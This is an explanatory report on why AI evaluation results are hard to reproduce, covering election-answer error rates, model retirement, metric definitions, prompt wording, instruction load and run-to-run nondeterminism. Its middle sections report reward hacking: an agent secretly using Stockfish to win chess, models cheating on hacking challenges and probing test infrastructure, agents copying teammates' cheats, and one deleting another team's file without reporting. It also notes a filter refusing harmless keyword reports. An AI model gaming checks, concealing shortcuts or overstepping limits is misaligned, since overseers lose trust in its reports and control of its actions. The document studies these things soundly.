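Anthropic's objection is plausible, because companies supply much of their election information through features added around the model. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms* describes banners in Claude that draw on voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit, and notes that ChatGPT uses web search to strengthen its answers. A script that sends questions to an API and saves the text would miss the banners, and would get search results only if the tester had switched search on. The public mostly uses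 the app, and Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that about 0.51% of US conversations there are about elections or voting. If the app did better than the API, Claude's one-in-three error rate would overstate how often voters were reading errors.

It would also affect the overall figure. If each service supplied an equal share of the answers, and Claude's app was wrong only as often as ChatGPT, the combined error rate would fall from about 14% to about 11%. The main finding, that these services gave voters a substantial number of wrong answers, would still hold.

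The nonprofit's reply is the right kind of evidence because it compares the two interfaces directly. If Claude did about equally badly on the web, missing safeguards can't be the main reason for its errors. The strength of this evidence depends on what "comparable" means and how many questions the researchers asked on the web. With 100 answers from each interface and an error rate of about one in three, the difference between the two rates would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A comparison of that size could miss a safeguard that prevented a quarter of the errors, but would probably detect one that prevented most of them.

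The date of the web comparison matters too. Anthropic published its election plans on 14 October, midway through the month the researchers sampled. The next day, The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that the company would add official voting information from Democracy Works to the chatbot. Claude on the web may therefore have changed during October, even if the model stayed the same. A comparison from early October would be weak evidence of what voters saw in the last days before the election.

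The figures for Copilot have a similar problem. Microsoft told NPR that it had since improved Copilot's election answers. If that is true, repeating the test now should give a lower error rate, but that would not show that October's rate was wrong. The correct answer to a question like "when is the deadline to register?" also depends on the day someone asks, so a faithful repeat would have to wait for another election.

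### Retired models

A company can also withdraw a model. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would stop supporting Codex, a model for writing computer code. Kapoor and Narayanan objected in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. They found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts and thought the number that used it was probably higher. They argued that without access to the original model, nobody could tell whether a result failed to replicate because the paper was flawed or because the model had changed.

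OpenAI responded to the criticism by letting researchers apply for continued access to Codex, but promised it only "for a limited period of time". It advised users to move to GPT-3.5, which did worse in some settings. At that time OpenAI also kept snapshots of its newer models for only three months, less time than many papers spend in peer review.

Companies now usually give more notice. OpenAI lists each model as active, deprecated or shut down, and emails affected customers when it decides to retire one. A deprecated model still works until its shutdown date, so this period is the last chance to repeat a test on it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the period lasted 91 days for "chatgpt-4o-latest" in the winter of 2025–26 and 60 days for "codex-mini-latest". Some older image models got six months in OpenAI's 2026 notices. A guide for developers, *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, gives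 the current minimum as three months for specialised models, such as the chat and Codex variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. It adds that OpenAI can shorten these periods for safety or legal reasons.

Preview models deserve particular caution, because testers may want them for features that the standard models lack. An OpenAI email, reposted by a user as *Deprecation notice*, set a shutdown date of 23 July 2026 for a batch of older models. The batch included two preview versions of GPT-4o for web search, the feature a tester would need to imitate a chatbot that looks things up.

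Dated snapshots of the main models last longer. OpenAI will shut down the GPT-5 snapshot of 7 August 2025 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. Other teams have had more than a year to repeat tests run in its first week, but will have only a few weeks to repeat tests run this autumn, perhaps to compare it with newer models.

An alias can keep working after the company shuts down the dated snapshot behind it. In *Clarification needed*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked whether "gpt-5-mini" would do so, and which model it would then refer to. If the company points the alias to a newer model, an old test script runs normally and produces a new score, whereas shutting down the alias would stop the script with an error and show the tester that the model was gone. Unless testers check the version name in each response, they can't tell whether the model has changed or the original result has failed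 to reproduce.

Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it also committed to keeping the weights of all such models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore, in principle, bring back an old version of Claude to settle a dispute about it. But this doesn't give outsiders access to the weights, and fully repeating a test might also require the filters, system prompt and serving software used at the time.

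OpenAI has since shut down GPT-4, so anyone reopening the dispute over prime numbers can work only from saved answers. The answers Chen and colleagues released show which numbers GPT-4 called prime in March 2023, but not how well it would have done on Narayanan and Kapoor's harder composites with a differently worded prompt.

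## What exactly was asked, and what was counted?

Even when the model stays the same, a percentage can depend heavily on how testers calculate it, as in the dispute over code written by GPT-4. Anyone repeating a result therefore needs to know exactly what the testers asked and how they turned the answers into a number.

### Four percentages from 30 conversations

The invented research group from earlier ran each of its six scenarios five times. The chatbot failed five times in scenario A, three times in B, twice in C, once each in D and E, and never in F. The group reported a failure rate of 40%, or 12 of 30 runs, but it could have reported at least three other figures.

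| Figure | Calculation | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 of 30 conversations ended in failure | How often the chatbot fails across these scenarios |
| 83% | 5 of 6 scenarios produced at least one failure | How many of the situations can lead to failure |
| 33% | 2 of 6 scenarios produced failures in most runs | In how many situations failure is the usual outcome |
| 17% | 1 of 6 scenarios produced a failure every time | In how many situations failure is consistent |

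All four figures are correct. The 40% estimates how often users will run into the problem, provided that the six scenarios resemble real use. A company searching for weaknesses may care more about the 83%. But a headline saying that the chatbot "fails 83% of the time" would be false, because the 83% is a share of scenarios, not conversations.

The 83% and the 17% also depend on the number of runs. If the chatbot fails 10% of the time in some scenario, there is a 41% chance of seeing at least one failure in five runs and an 88% chance in 20. Adding runs can only raise the share of scenarios with at least one failure and lower the share that fail every time. A second team that ran each scenario 20 times could easily get 100% instead of 83%, even if the chatbot had not changed.

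The group also needs to define failure by something that a grader can see in the text. "Gave up a correct answer" might include a reply such as "You may be right, but I still think it was 1912", or it might include only replies that state the wrong date as fact. This is the threshold. If the chatbot gives way after one objection and recovers after the next, a rule based on its final answer counts a success, while a rule based on all its answers counts a failure. (Graders can also misapply a clear rule, a problem discussed later.)

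The evaluation also needs a rule for counting refusals and technical errors. Suppose the chatbot refused to continue or the connection dropped in six of the 18 conversations without a failure. Counting those six as successes gives the original failure rate of 40%. Leaving them out gives 12 failures in 24 conversations, or 50%, and counting them as failures gives 60%.

Finally, the group has to decide how to combine its runs. With five runs of every scenario, pooling all the conversations and averaging the six scenarios' failure rates both give 40%. If the group had run scenario A another 20 times and the chatbot had failed every time, the pooled rate would be 32 out of 50, or 64%, but the average of the six scenarios' rates would still be 40%.

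Naming a standard metric does not fully specify how a score was calculated. BLEU, for example, is a common measure of how closely a text matches a reference version. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that BLEU scores in different papers are not comparable, because the programs that calculate them differ in how they split text into words and treat capital letters. It also cites a survey that found inconsistent metrics and unreported settings across language-processing research.

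### The best of eleven phrases

Testers who try several versions of a prompt must also decide how to combine the results. The study that introduced EmotionPrompt, which adds an emotional remark to a question, tried 11 remarks on six models and advertised a relative improvement of 115%. According to Vaugrante and colleagues, the study focused on whichever remark performed best. When they averaged its published results over all the remarks, the relative improvement was 4.42% on tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, and 2.58% across all the study's tasks.

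Readers can't tell how much a relative improvement matters without the starting score. A relative improvement of 115% takes a score of 10 to 21.5, and a score of 2 to 4.3. One of 4.42% takes a score of 10 to about 10.4.

Picking the best remark after seeing the results makes the technique look better than it is, even if none of the remarks works. If 11 useless remarks were each tested on a different set of 200 questions, and the model gets about 75% of such questions right, the best of the 11 would typically score about five percentage points above the model's true level by chance. It would be fairer to choose the remark on one set of questions and measure the improvement on another. That result would be useful to a company that can test all 11, but the average improvement across the remarks is a better guide for someone who adds one to a prompt without testing it.

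In their own test of EmotionPrompt, Vaugrante and colleagues chose a remark at random for each question. They left out "Are you sure?" because the models tended to reply to it instead of solving the problem.

The advice to tell a model that it is an expert was based on a different kind of metric. The original study reported that GPT-4's answers were better with this instruction 48.5% of the time. Since this is less than half, readers also need to know how many of the remaining comparisons were ties and how many were losses. The 48.5% figure doesn't directly conflict with the tiny gain that Vaugrante and colleagues found, because they measured accuracy, and answers can be fuller or clearer without being correct more often.

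### How much wording can matter

Where the original studies had not published their prompts, Vaugrante and colleagues wrote new ones from the descriptions. They had little choice, but a small change in wording can change the result. Even correcting typos changes the test, and they found punctuation problems in 10.9% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, one of the datasets they used.

Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from tests of whether AI agents cheat. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes a task's check without doing what the task was meant to require.

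Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, closely repeated an earlier chess test on GPT-6 Astra. In the prompt, Hoang told Astra that the test would evaluate "your ability to play chess", but the test environment gave it access to Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Astra used Stockfish in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the program in its final output. Hoang then changed the phrase to "your own ability" and linked it to a file that defined this as what the model could work out for itself. In all five new games, Astra read the file at the start, did not use Stockfish, and lost.

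Chance can't explain a change from 20 out of 20 to none out of five, even though five games is a small number. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. That is plausible, although Astra's silence about Stockfish counts somewhat against an innocent misunderstanding. The new file also came close to banning outside help, so the result doesn't show whether Astra misread the earlier rule or took advantage of its vagueness. Either way, someone who knew only that the testers had asked Astra to play chess couldn't predict which result a rerun would give.

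*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a larger experiment by the security company Dreadnode, which gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges, each with three versions of the prompt. One version had no warning about cheating. Another told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution. The strictest listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The measured rate of cheating was 33.0% without a warning and 8.5% with the strictest prompt. The models that still cheated also searched the web less and probed the test's own infrastructure more, so counting only web searches would have exaggerated the improvement.

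In four models, the rate of cheating rose after a warning, but this is weaker evidence than the overall fall. The experiment had 1,518 runs, which works out at one for each combination of model, challenge and prompt. Each model therefore had only 23 runs with each prompt, so one extra case of cheating would raise its rate by more than four percentage points. The overall rates are based on 506 runs per prompt.

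A prompt also includes whatever else the agent can see. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which were built on six models and could see their teammates' submitted work. In some, Vaid changed only the label on a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, and a smaller majority copied it when it was labelled as rejected. A second team would need the whole shared record, including the labels, to reproduce either result.

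The answer format also matters. It is part of the later dispute over ChatGPT Health's rate of 33 out of 64, which came from a test that required it to choose from fixed answers.

### What Gray Swan counted as cheating

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes a comparison of how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan defines its metric as the "share of runs in which the agent cheated, mean of 25 scenarios", so it counts runs and averages the results across scenarios.

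Faisal defines cheating more broadly than the word suggests, to include three forms: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Many people would call this overstepping rather than cheating, so the 62.8% figure probably overstates how often Gemini 3.8 Flash fakes its results.

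Other evaluators define cheating differently:

- Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents programming problems and looked for behaviour such as writing in the answers to known tests or editing the test files.
- Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, looked for shortcuts that included skipping checks, inferring answers from information stored alongside the task, and tampering with the functions that evaluate the work.
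- NIST has a category called "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task with information that it was not supposed to have.
- The UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, is concerned with models that pursue a goal through "unintended or unauthorised means". It found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

Deleting another team's file would fit AISI's broad description but probably not the behaviours in the other three items. A model could therefore behave the same way in all of these evaluations and still have very different cheating rates.

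The denominators also vary. In Dreadnode's experiment, models that were not warned about cheating passed 41.5% of the challenges on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Passes that involved cheating therefore made up 15.4% of all runs, or 37.1% of all passes. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with NIST's finding of cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of security challenges. But the 0.3% is a share of all logs, so the 15.4% is the fairer comparison. It is about 50 times NIST's figure, while the 37.1% is more than 120 times that figure.

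That is still a very large gap, and differences in the models and the detection method could account for some of it. NIST analysed records collected for other purposes, and the number of samples varied by task and model. It warns that its review tool may have missed some cheating, and presents its figures as what the tool detected, "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

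Gray Swan's rates are also easy to misread as shares of scenarios. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, which is impossible, because one scenario out of 25 is already 4%. High rates can be misread too. A model could score about 63% by cheating almost every time in 16 scenarios and never in the other nine, or by cheating in most runs of all 25, and someone choosing a model for a particular job would want to know which.

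The number of runs is less clear. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, each model would have 125 runs, every rate would be a multiple of 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have cheated once. But Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% are not multiples of 0.8%, so probably some scenarios had several variants or some runs dropped out. Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, so a rerun that gave 7% would be little reason to think the model had changed.

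Gray Swan lets anyone reuse its chart data, which according to Faisal include results for each model in each of the test's 11 environments. Readers can therefore see whether a model cheats everywhere or only in a few settings. They can't rerun the 25 scenarios, because Gray Swan keeps its test items private. Another team could write its own scenarios and give them to the same models, but this would be a replication. If it found a rate of 30% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the new scenarios might have offered fewer opportunities to cheat.

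Gray Swan keeps the items private so they don't end up in training data, which is a good reason. If a company trained a model on them, the model might learn to behave well in those 25 situations and still cheat in others. But the secrecy means readers have to trust Gray Swan's account of what happened in each run. Faisal notes that the firm pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

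*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in computer tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. Unlike Gray Swan, Efroni released all the test environments and the records of what the agents did, so other researchers can rerun the tasks and check individual verdicts. Efroni's results are therefore easier to reproduce today, but developers can also train on the released material, so Gray Swan's scenarios may remain a fair test of new models for longer.

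## How heavy was the load on the model?

To repeat a stress test, a second team has to know how the original testers counted the model's failures and how hard they pushed it. How hard they pushed it depends largely on load, meaning how much the model has to handle at once. (The next section covers server load, which is separate.) Testers can raise load in several ways, each measured in its own unit.

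| Kind of load | Possible unit | What the unit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of instructions | Instructions | Whether they conflict, and how hard each one is alone |
| Input length | Tokens | How much of the text is relevant |
| Answer length | Tokens | Whether the answer fits within the output limit |
| Turns | Messages from the user | Whether each message adds information or changes the task |
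| Parallel tasks | Tasks or items in one prompt | How much longer the prompt and answer become |
| Intrinsic difficulty | Facts or steps that the model must combine | Whether the model met similar problems in training |
| Social pressure | Rounds of pushback | What the user says in each round |

A claim that a chatbot failed "under heavy load" gives no measure of the load, so nobody can repeat the test behind it. Suppose the invented research group had written only that its chatbot gave up correct answers "under heavy pressure". One team trying to repeat the test might object once and another ten times, and neither would know whether it had succeeded. Reporting the number of objections isn't enough either, because asking "Are you sure?" ten times is a different kind of pressure from making ten new arguments.

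Testing at a single level of load also can't show where behaviour breaks down. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados gave models many items to process in one prompt, such as a batch of film reviews. Performance fell slightly with 20 to 100 items and collapsed with larger batches, so a test with 50 items would have missed the collapse. A task can also be too hard before any load is added. In *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, Adapala (2025) added irrelevant text to reasoning problems, but two small open-weight models scored 0% even without it. Their scores could not fall any lower, so the test could not show whether the extra text affected them.

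### Up to 500 keywords in one report

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) used a test called IFScale, which asked 20 models to write a business report that included certain words, such as "accountability". Each word counted as one instruction. The number of instructions rose from 10 to 500 in steps of 10, with five random lists at each step, and a program searched the reports for the exact words. At 500 instructions, the best model followed 68%.

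Jaroslawicz and colleagues described three shapes of decline:

- Threshold: o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to 150 instructions or more, then declined faster and varied more between runs.
- Linear: GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily.
- Exponential: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped steeply after a few instructions, then levelled off. Models of this kind ended up following about 7% to 15%.

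A test with only 100 instructions would not have shown o3's decline at higher counts. Testing only with 500 would have made o3 (62.8%) and Grok 3 (61.9%) look similar, though o3's results varied much more from run to run.

The scores are more certain than the pattern of their decline as instructions are added. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored 5,993 of the saved reports and put Gemini 2.5 Pro at 67% to 69% for 500 instructions, close to the original result. But it appears to class that model's decline as linear, where Jaroslawicz and colleagues saw a threshold. The two analyses may have fitted different curves, so a second team should compare the scores at each step instead of the labels given to the curves.

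IFScale's percentages also depend on which reports it accepted. The software asked again if a model refused, gave a bare list of words, or wrote something that another model, o4-mini, judged incoherent. This rule stops a model from succeeding by just copying out the list. The model must fit every keyword into a coherent report, which gets harder as keywords make up more of the text. At 500 instructions, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword. o3's score may partly reflect a tendency to write short reports.

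In May 2026 the software company Arize repeated the test on three of the original models, just before their retirement. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026) reports differences from the original results of under three percentage points with few instructions and about ten points with 500. Arize attributes the larger difference to noise. If each keyword were an independent trial, five reports with 500 keywords each would give a margin of error of only about three points, so noise could explain the difference only if results varied a good deal from one report to the next. The curves still had the same shapes as before.

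The newer models that Arize tried followed all 500 instructions, so Arize built a 10,000-word vocabulary and kept raising the number of instructions. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. These results rest on few runs, as Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5.

Some of the failures at these levels had little to do with keeping track of instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused, apparently because a safety filter reacted to chance combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output budget on hidden reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped and wrote that so many terms would not fit in a coherent report. A tester who counted only missing keywords would have attributed all these failures to the number of instructions.

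### When instructions conflict

Twenty mixed instructions can be harder for a model to follow than hundreds of keywords. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) combined up to 20 instructions about format, length, wording and content. Given one at a time, all three models tested followed about 96% of instructions. Given 20 at once, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

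Part of this decline comes from the test itself, because Anand and Chattaraj drew the instructions at random without removing contradictions. Some prompts required both at most 50 words and at least 150. The instruction to answer in JSON, a format for structured data, conflicts with nine others, such as those that require headings. A set of 20 drawn from their pool of 22 includes the JSON instruction 91% of the time, along with at least seven of those nine. A model that answers in JSON can then follow at most 13 of the 20 instructions, or 65%. Anand and Chattaraj report the contradictory pairs separately, but someone who saw only "20 instructions" would not know that a perfect score was impossible.

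Instructions also differ in difficulty, so two lists of ten instructions could place very different loads on a model. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) found in *When Instructions Multiply* that GPT-4o succeeded 62% of the time when told to write an exact number of characters, and every time when told to add a title.

The same load can look mild or overwhelming depending on the metric. Kutomanov (2026) notes in *Instruction Capacity*, a review of such tests, that when GPT-4o was given ten instructions at once in Harada and colleagues' test, it followed 85% of individual instructions but followed all ten in only 21% of answers. (With an LLM judge, the second figure was about three times as high, a problem discussed later.) In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) measured the share of answers that broke no rules, which was almost zero for all five models by 80 rules. A model that follows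 each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would follow all of them in under 2% of answers.

### A unit made of word replacements

Kutomanov designed a test to avoid these problems. The model receives a text of unconnected words and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", which means it should replace every "lake" with "stone" and leave the other words alone. The load is the number of rules. No word appears in two rules, so the rules can't conflict, and the text has no meaning that a replacement could spoil.

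The test has four steps:

1. A program draws words at random from a list of 2,220 short nouns and builds the rules and the text. Six numbers fix the whole task, so anyone can generate it again exactly.
2. The model rewrites the text.
3. A program compares the result with the correct version, line by line. Each place where a rule applies is one trial, either right or wrong. In one published example, two rules each apply five times in a 20-word text, which gives ten trials.
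4. A statistical model estimates how the chance of a right replacement depends on the length of the text, the position in the answer, the number of rules, the rule's place in the list, and the replacement density (the share of the text's distinct words that have a rule).

Kutomanov ran the test on a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o mini, with 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. This took 2,958 requests, which contained 642,430 trials and would have cost about $6 at OpenAI's prices. The resulting "instruction capacity" was about 37–38 rules at a success rate of 95%, and about 18–19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

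The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 95% chance has log-odds of about 2.9. In the easiest conditions (one rule, a short text and sparse replacements), the fitted log-odds for GPT-4o mini are 18.8. Because some tasks are harder than others, a typical task needs log-odds of about 5.0 for the overall success rate to be 95%. The log-odds can therefore fall by about 13.8 before the overall success rate drops below 95%.

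Each extra rule then has a price. Doubling the length of the list costs 0.43, and rules further down the list cost more than early ones. The total price of *m* rules is

0.43 × log₂(*m*) + the sum, for each rule *r* from 2 to *m*, of 0.041 × (*r*^0.74 − 1)

and the capacity is the *m* at which this total reaches 13.8.

This makes "37–38 rules at 95%" easy to misread. The total adds up the losses for every rule in the list, but only the losses for the list's length and for the rule being applied affect any one replacement. For the last of 37 rules, these come to about 2.8. By Kutomanov's coefficients, GPT-4o mini would therefore make well over 95% of its replacements correctly with 37 rules in the easiest conditions. Kutomanov acknowledges that the capacity is not the point where the success rate of an individual replacement falls to 95%, but the paper's summary suggests that it is. The figure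 may be useful for comparing models, but it doesn't predict a percentage that a second team should see.

The easiest conditions also can't all hold at once with 37 rules. If only one distinct word in 16 has a rule, the text must have at least 592 words, but length alone begins to reduce accuracy at around 274 words.

Kutomanov calls the lower figure of 18–19 rules the "guaranteed" capacity, but it too assumes the start of a short answer. In one comparison, GPT-4o mini had eight rules both times. It made nearly all the replacements correctly in a text with 64 distinct words, but only about half in a shorter text with eight distinct words, all of which needed replacing. This is good evidence that the number of rules does not fully measure load, even when the rules are identical and independent.

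In a third of the requests, GPT-4o mini skipped, merged or added lines, or stopped early. This happened more often with longer texts and denser replacements. For a given length and density, the number of rules made no difference.

### Can the same unit measure any prompt?

Kutomanov hopes to use replacement rules to measure how much load any prompt puts on the model. A tester would add the prompt to the word-replacement task, see how far accuracy fell, and work out how many extra rules would have caused the same fall. This method assumes that all load affects the model in the same way as extra rules, which Kutomanov says experiments have yet to establish.

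A single weight for the second task would hide how much its effect varies between instructions. Kutomanov's review describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal, who gave models formatting instructions along with a second task. Compliance fell by 2% to 21% overall, but by up to 50% for instructions that applied at the end of the answer, and hardly at all for prohibitions. The relative strength of models also depends on the task. In Anand and Chattaraj's test, GPT-5-mini was much worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at following 20 instructions while giving advice, but nearly as good while writing code.

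Different kinds of load can have different effects even within one puzzle. In *CogniLoad*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025) separately varied the number of steps, the complexity of each step and the share of irrelevant steps in logic puzzles about people who keep changing their socks, gloves and so on. Across 22 models, the number of steps mattered most. Going from 20 steps to 50 cut the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 71% to 40%, but GPT-5's only from 100% to 98%. Kaiser and colleagues capped the puzzle and answer together at about 32,000 tokens, so some of the decline may have come from models running out of room to reason.

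A prompt could also seem heavy because it conflicts with the task used to weigh it. For example, "answer in at most 50 words" contradicts a task that requires the model to rewrite 500 words. Accuracy would collapse and the prompt would seem extremely heavy, though it contains one easy instruction. A fair check of the method would be to test whether two different prompts with the same weight do equal harm to a third task. For now, Kutomanov has a repeatable measure of one kind of load on one small model from 2024. A later section considers whether a collapse in accuracy under load reveals a capacity limit inside the model.

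### Load spread over a conversation

Load can also build up over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or solving a maths problem, into pieces. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs Jay needs and how fast they melt.

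The test covered 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. It included two controls that gave the model everything at once, either as the original instruction or as a list of the pieces used in the conversation. If a model does well with the list but badly in the conversation, the rewording can't be the cause.

Every model did worse in conversation, even when the conversation had only two turns. Most of the loss came from unreliability, which Laban and Hayashi define as the gap between a model's best and worst runs of the same task. Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it. The scoring was generous because a correct answer at any point counted as a success.

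The paper's abstract gives the average drop as 39%, a caption gives 35%, and the introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 percentage points, or 28% in relative terms. These may be different averages, but a second team that measured a 30% drop would need to know which one to compare it with.

The number of turns is also a poor measure of load by itself, because the model needed information that was withheld in these conversations. This makes them weak evidence about the effect of social pressure, where the model usually has all the facts from the start and the user just keeps objecting.

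*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tracked standing instructions over 25 turns and found that added turns affected some much more than others. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included a required five-digit incident number every time. Qwen 3.5 showed a similar contrast, though not all 12 models did. When Mittal added a second task, prohibitions held up best, so a tester can't assume that an instruction that survives one kind of load will survive another.

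Part of the difficulty may be finding old instructions. Kutomanov's review cites MMMT-IF, a 2024 test in which requirements accumulated over up to 20 turns. Repeating them all at the end raised compliance by about 22 percentage points. A script that repeats its instructions in every message therefore imposes a lighter load than one that gives them once, even over the same number of turns.

### Hard puzzles or long answers?

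The dispute over Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* shows how easily testers can confuse load with an output limit. Apple's researchers measured the size of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by the number of disks. But each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, because the shortest solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about ten tokens per move, the answer takes about 2,600 tokens for 8 disks, 41,000 for 12 and 82,000 for 13.

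Apple's limit was 64,000 tokens, which also had to cover the model's reasoning. Critics were therefore right that on the largest puzzles, such as those with 13 disks, a model may have failed to list the moves only because it ran out of tokens. The objection is much weaker for 8 disks, where the answer takes up only a small part of the limit. Apple's paper also reported that models reasoned less as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. This is evidence against the limit having cut them off, but a model might also give up early because the answer looks too long, as GPT-5.5 did in Arize's test.

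Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the test asking for only a few moves at a time, which largely rules out answer length as an explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures. But the rerun doesn't completely isolate the puzzle's difficulty, since working in stages may add its own load.

The river-crossing puzzles had a more basic fault, because some were unsolvable and failing them was no evidence of how much load a model could handle. Anand and Chattaraj's contradictory instructions had the same problem, since no model could follow all of them. Even among the solvable puzzles, the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, because the size of the boat also changes. Gemini succeeded with 100 pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three, but their boats were different sizes.

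Counting moves doesn't solve the problem either. Three pairs can cross the river in 11 moves, whereas a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini could usually solve, takes 127. A cleaner test would show the model a half-finished puzzle and ask only for the next correct move. The tester could then add disks without making the answer longer than one line.

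## Why do repeated runs differ, and how many are enough?

The same model often gives different answers when asked the same question twice, even if the company has changed nothing in between. Some of this variation is deliberate, and some is a side effect of how companies run their models. Testers can't remove all of it, so a percentage from 30 conversations is only an estimate, but they can calculate roughly how far off it might be.

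### How chance enters an answer

A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the usual formula:

P(token *i*) = e^(*yᵢ*/*T*) ÷ the sum of e^(*yⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens *j*

Here *yᵢ* is the token's score and *T* is the temperature. Suppose a user objects to a correct answer, and the chatbot's reply can start only with "No", which has a score of 2, or "Sorry", which has a score of 1.

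| Temperature | "No" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

Each word in a reply depends on the words before it, so a reply that starts with "Sorry" may well end by abandoning the correct answer. At temperature 1 this happens in about a quarter of conversations, so a tester who runs five conversations has a 21% chance of never seeing it.

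At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the highest-scoring token. *Temperature*, a documentation page from the AI company Cohere, states that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output".

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Atil and colleagues tested that assumption on five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They ran each model ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed (a number that is supposed to make random choices repeatable). On some sets, accuracy differed by up to 15% between the best and worst runs. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o answered 88 of 100 college maths questions correctly at least once, but only 44 correctly in all ten runs.

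Wording varied more between runs than answers did. On navigation puzzles, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6% of questions, but used identical text for only 46%. Some of the measured variation in answers may come from the program that extracted them, because its fixed rules could misread an unusual format. Models were less stable when they wrote more, which suggests that long conversations would vary at least as much as these multiple-choice tests.

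The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model does an enormous number of additions for each token, and a tiny difference can change which token the model picks when two have almost the same score.

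Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the change in order between runs to server load. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. Server load determines the batch size, so other people's use of the service can change the answer that a tester gets. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation. The Thinking Machines Lab paper rejects the common explanation that a chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order, because the usual calculations in language models give exactly the same result if the same set of requests comes in again.

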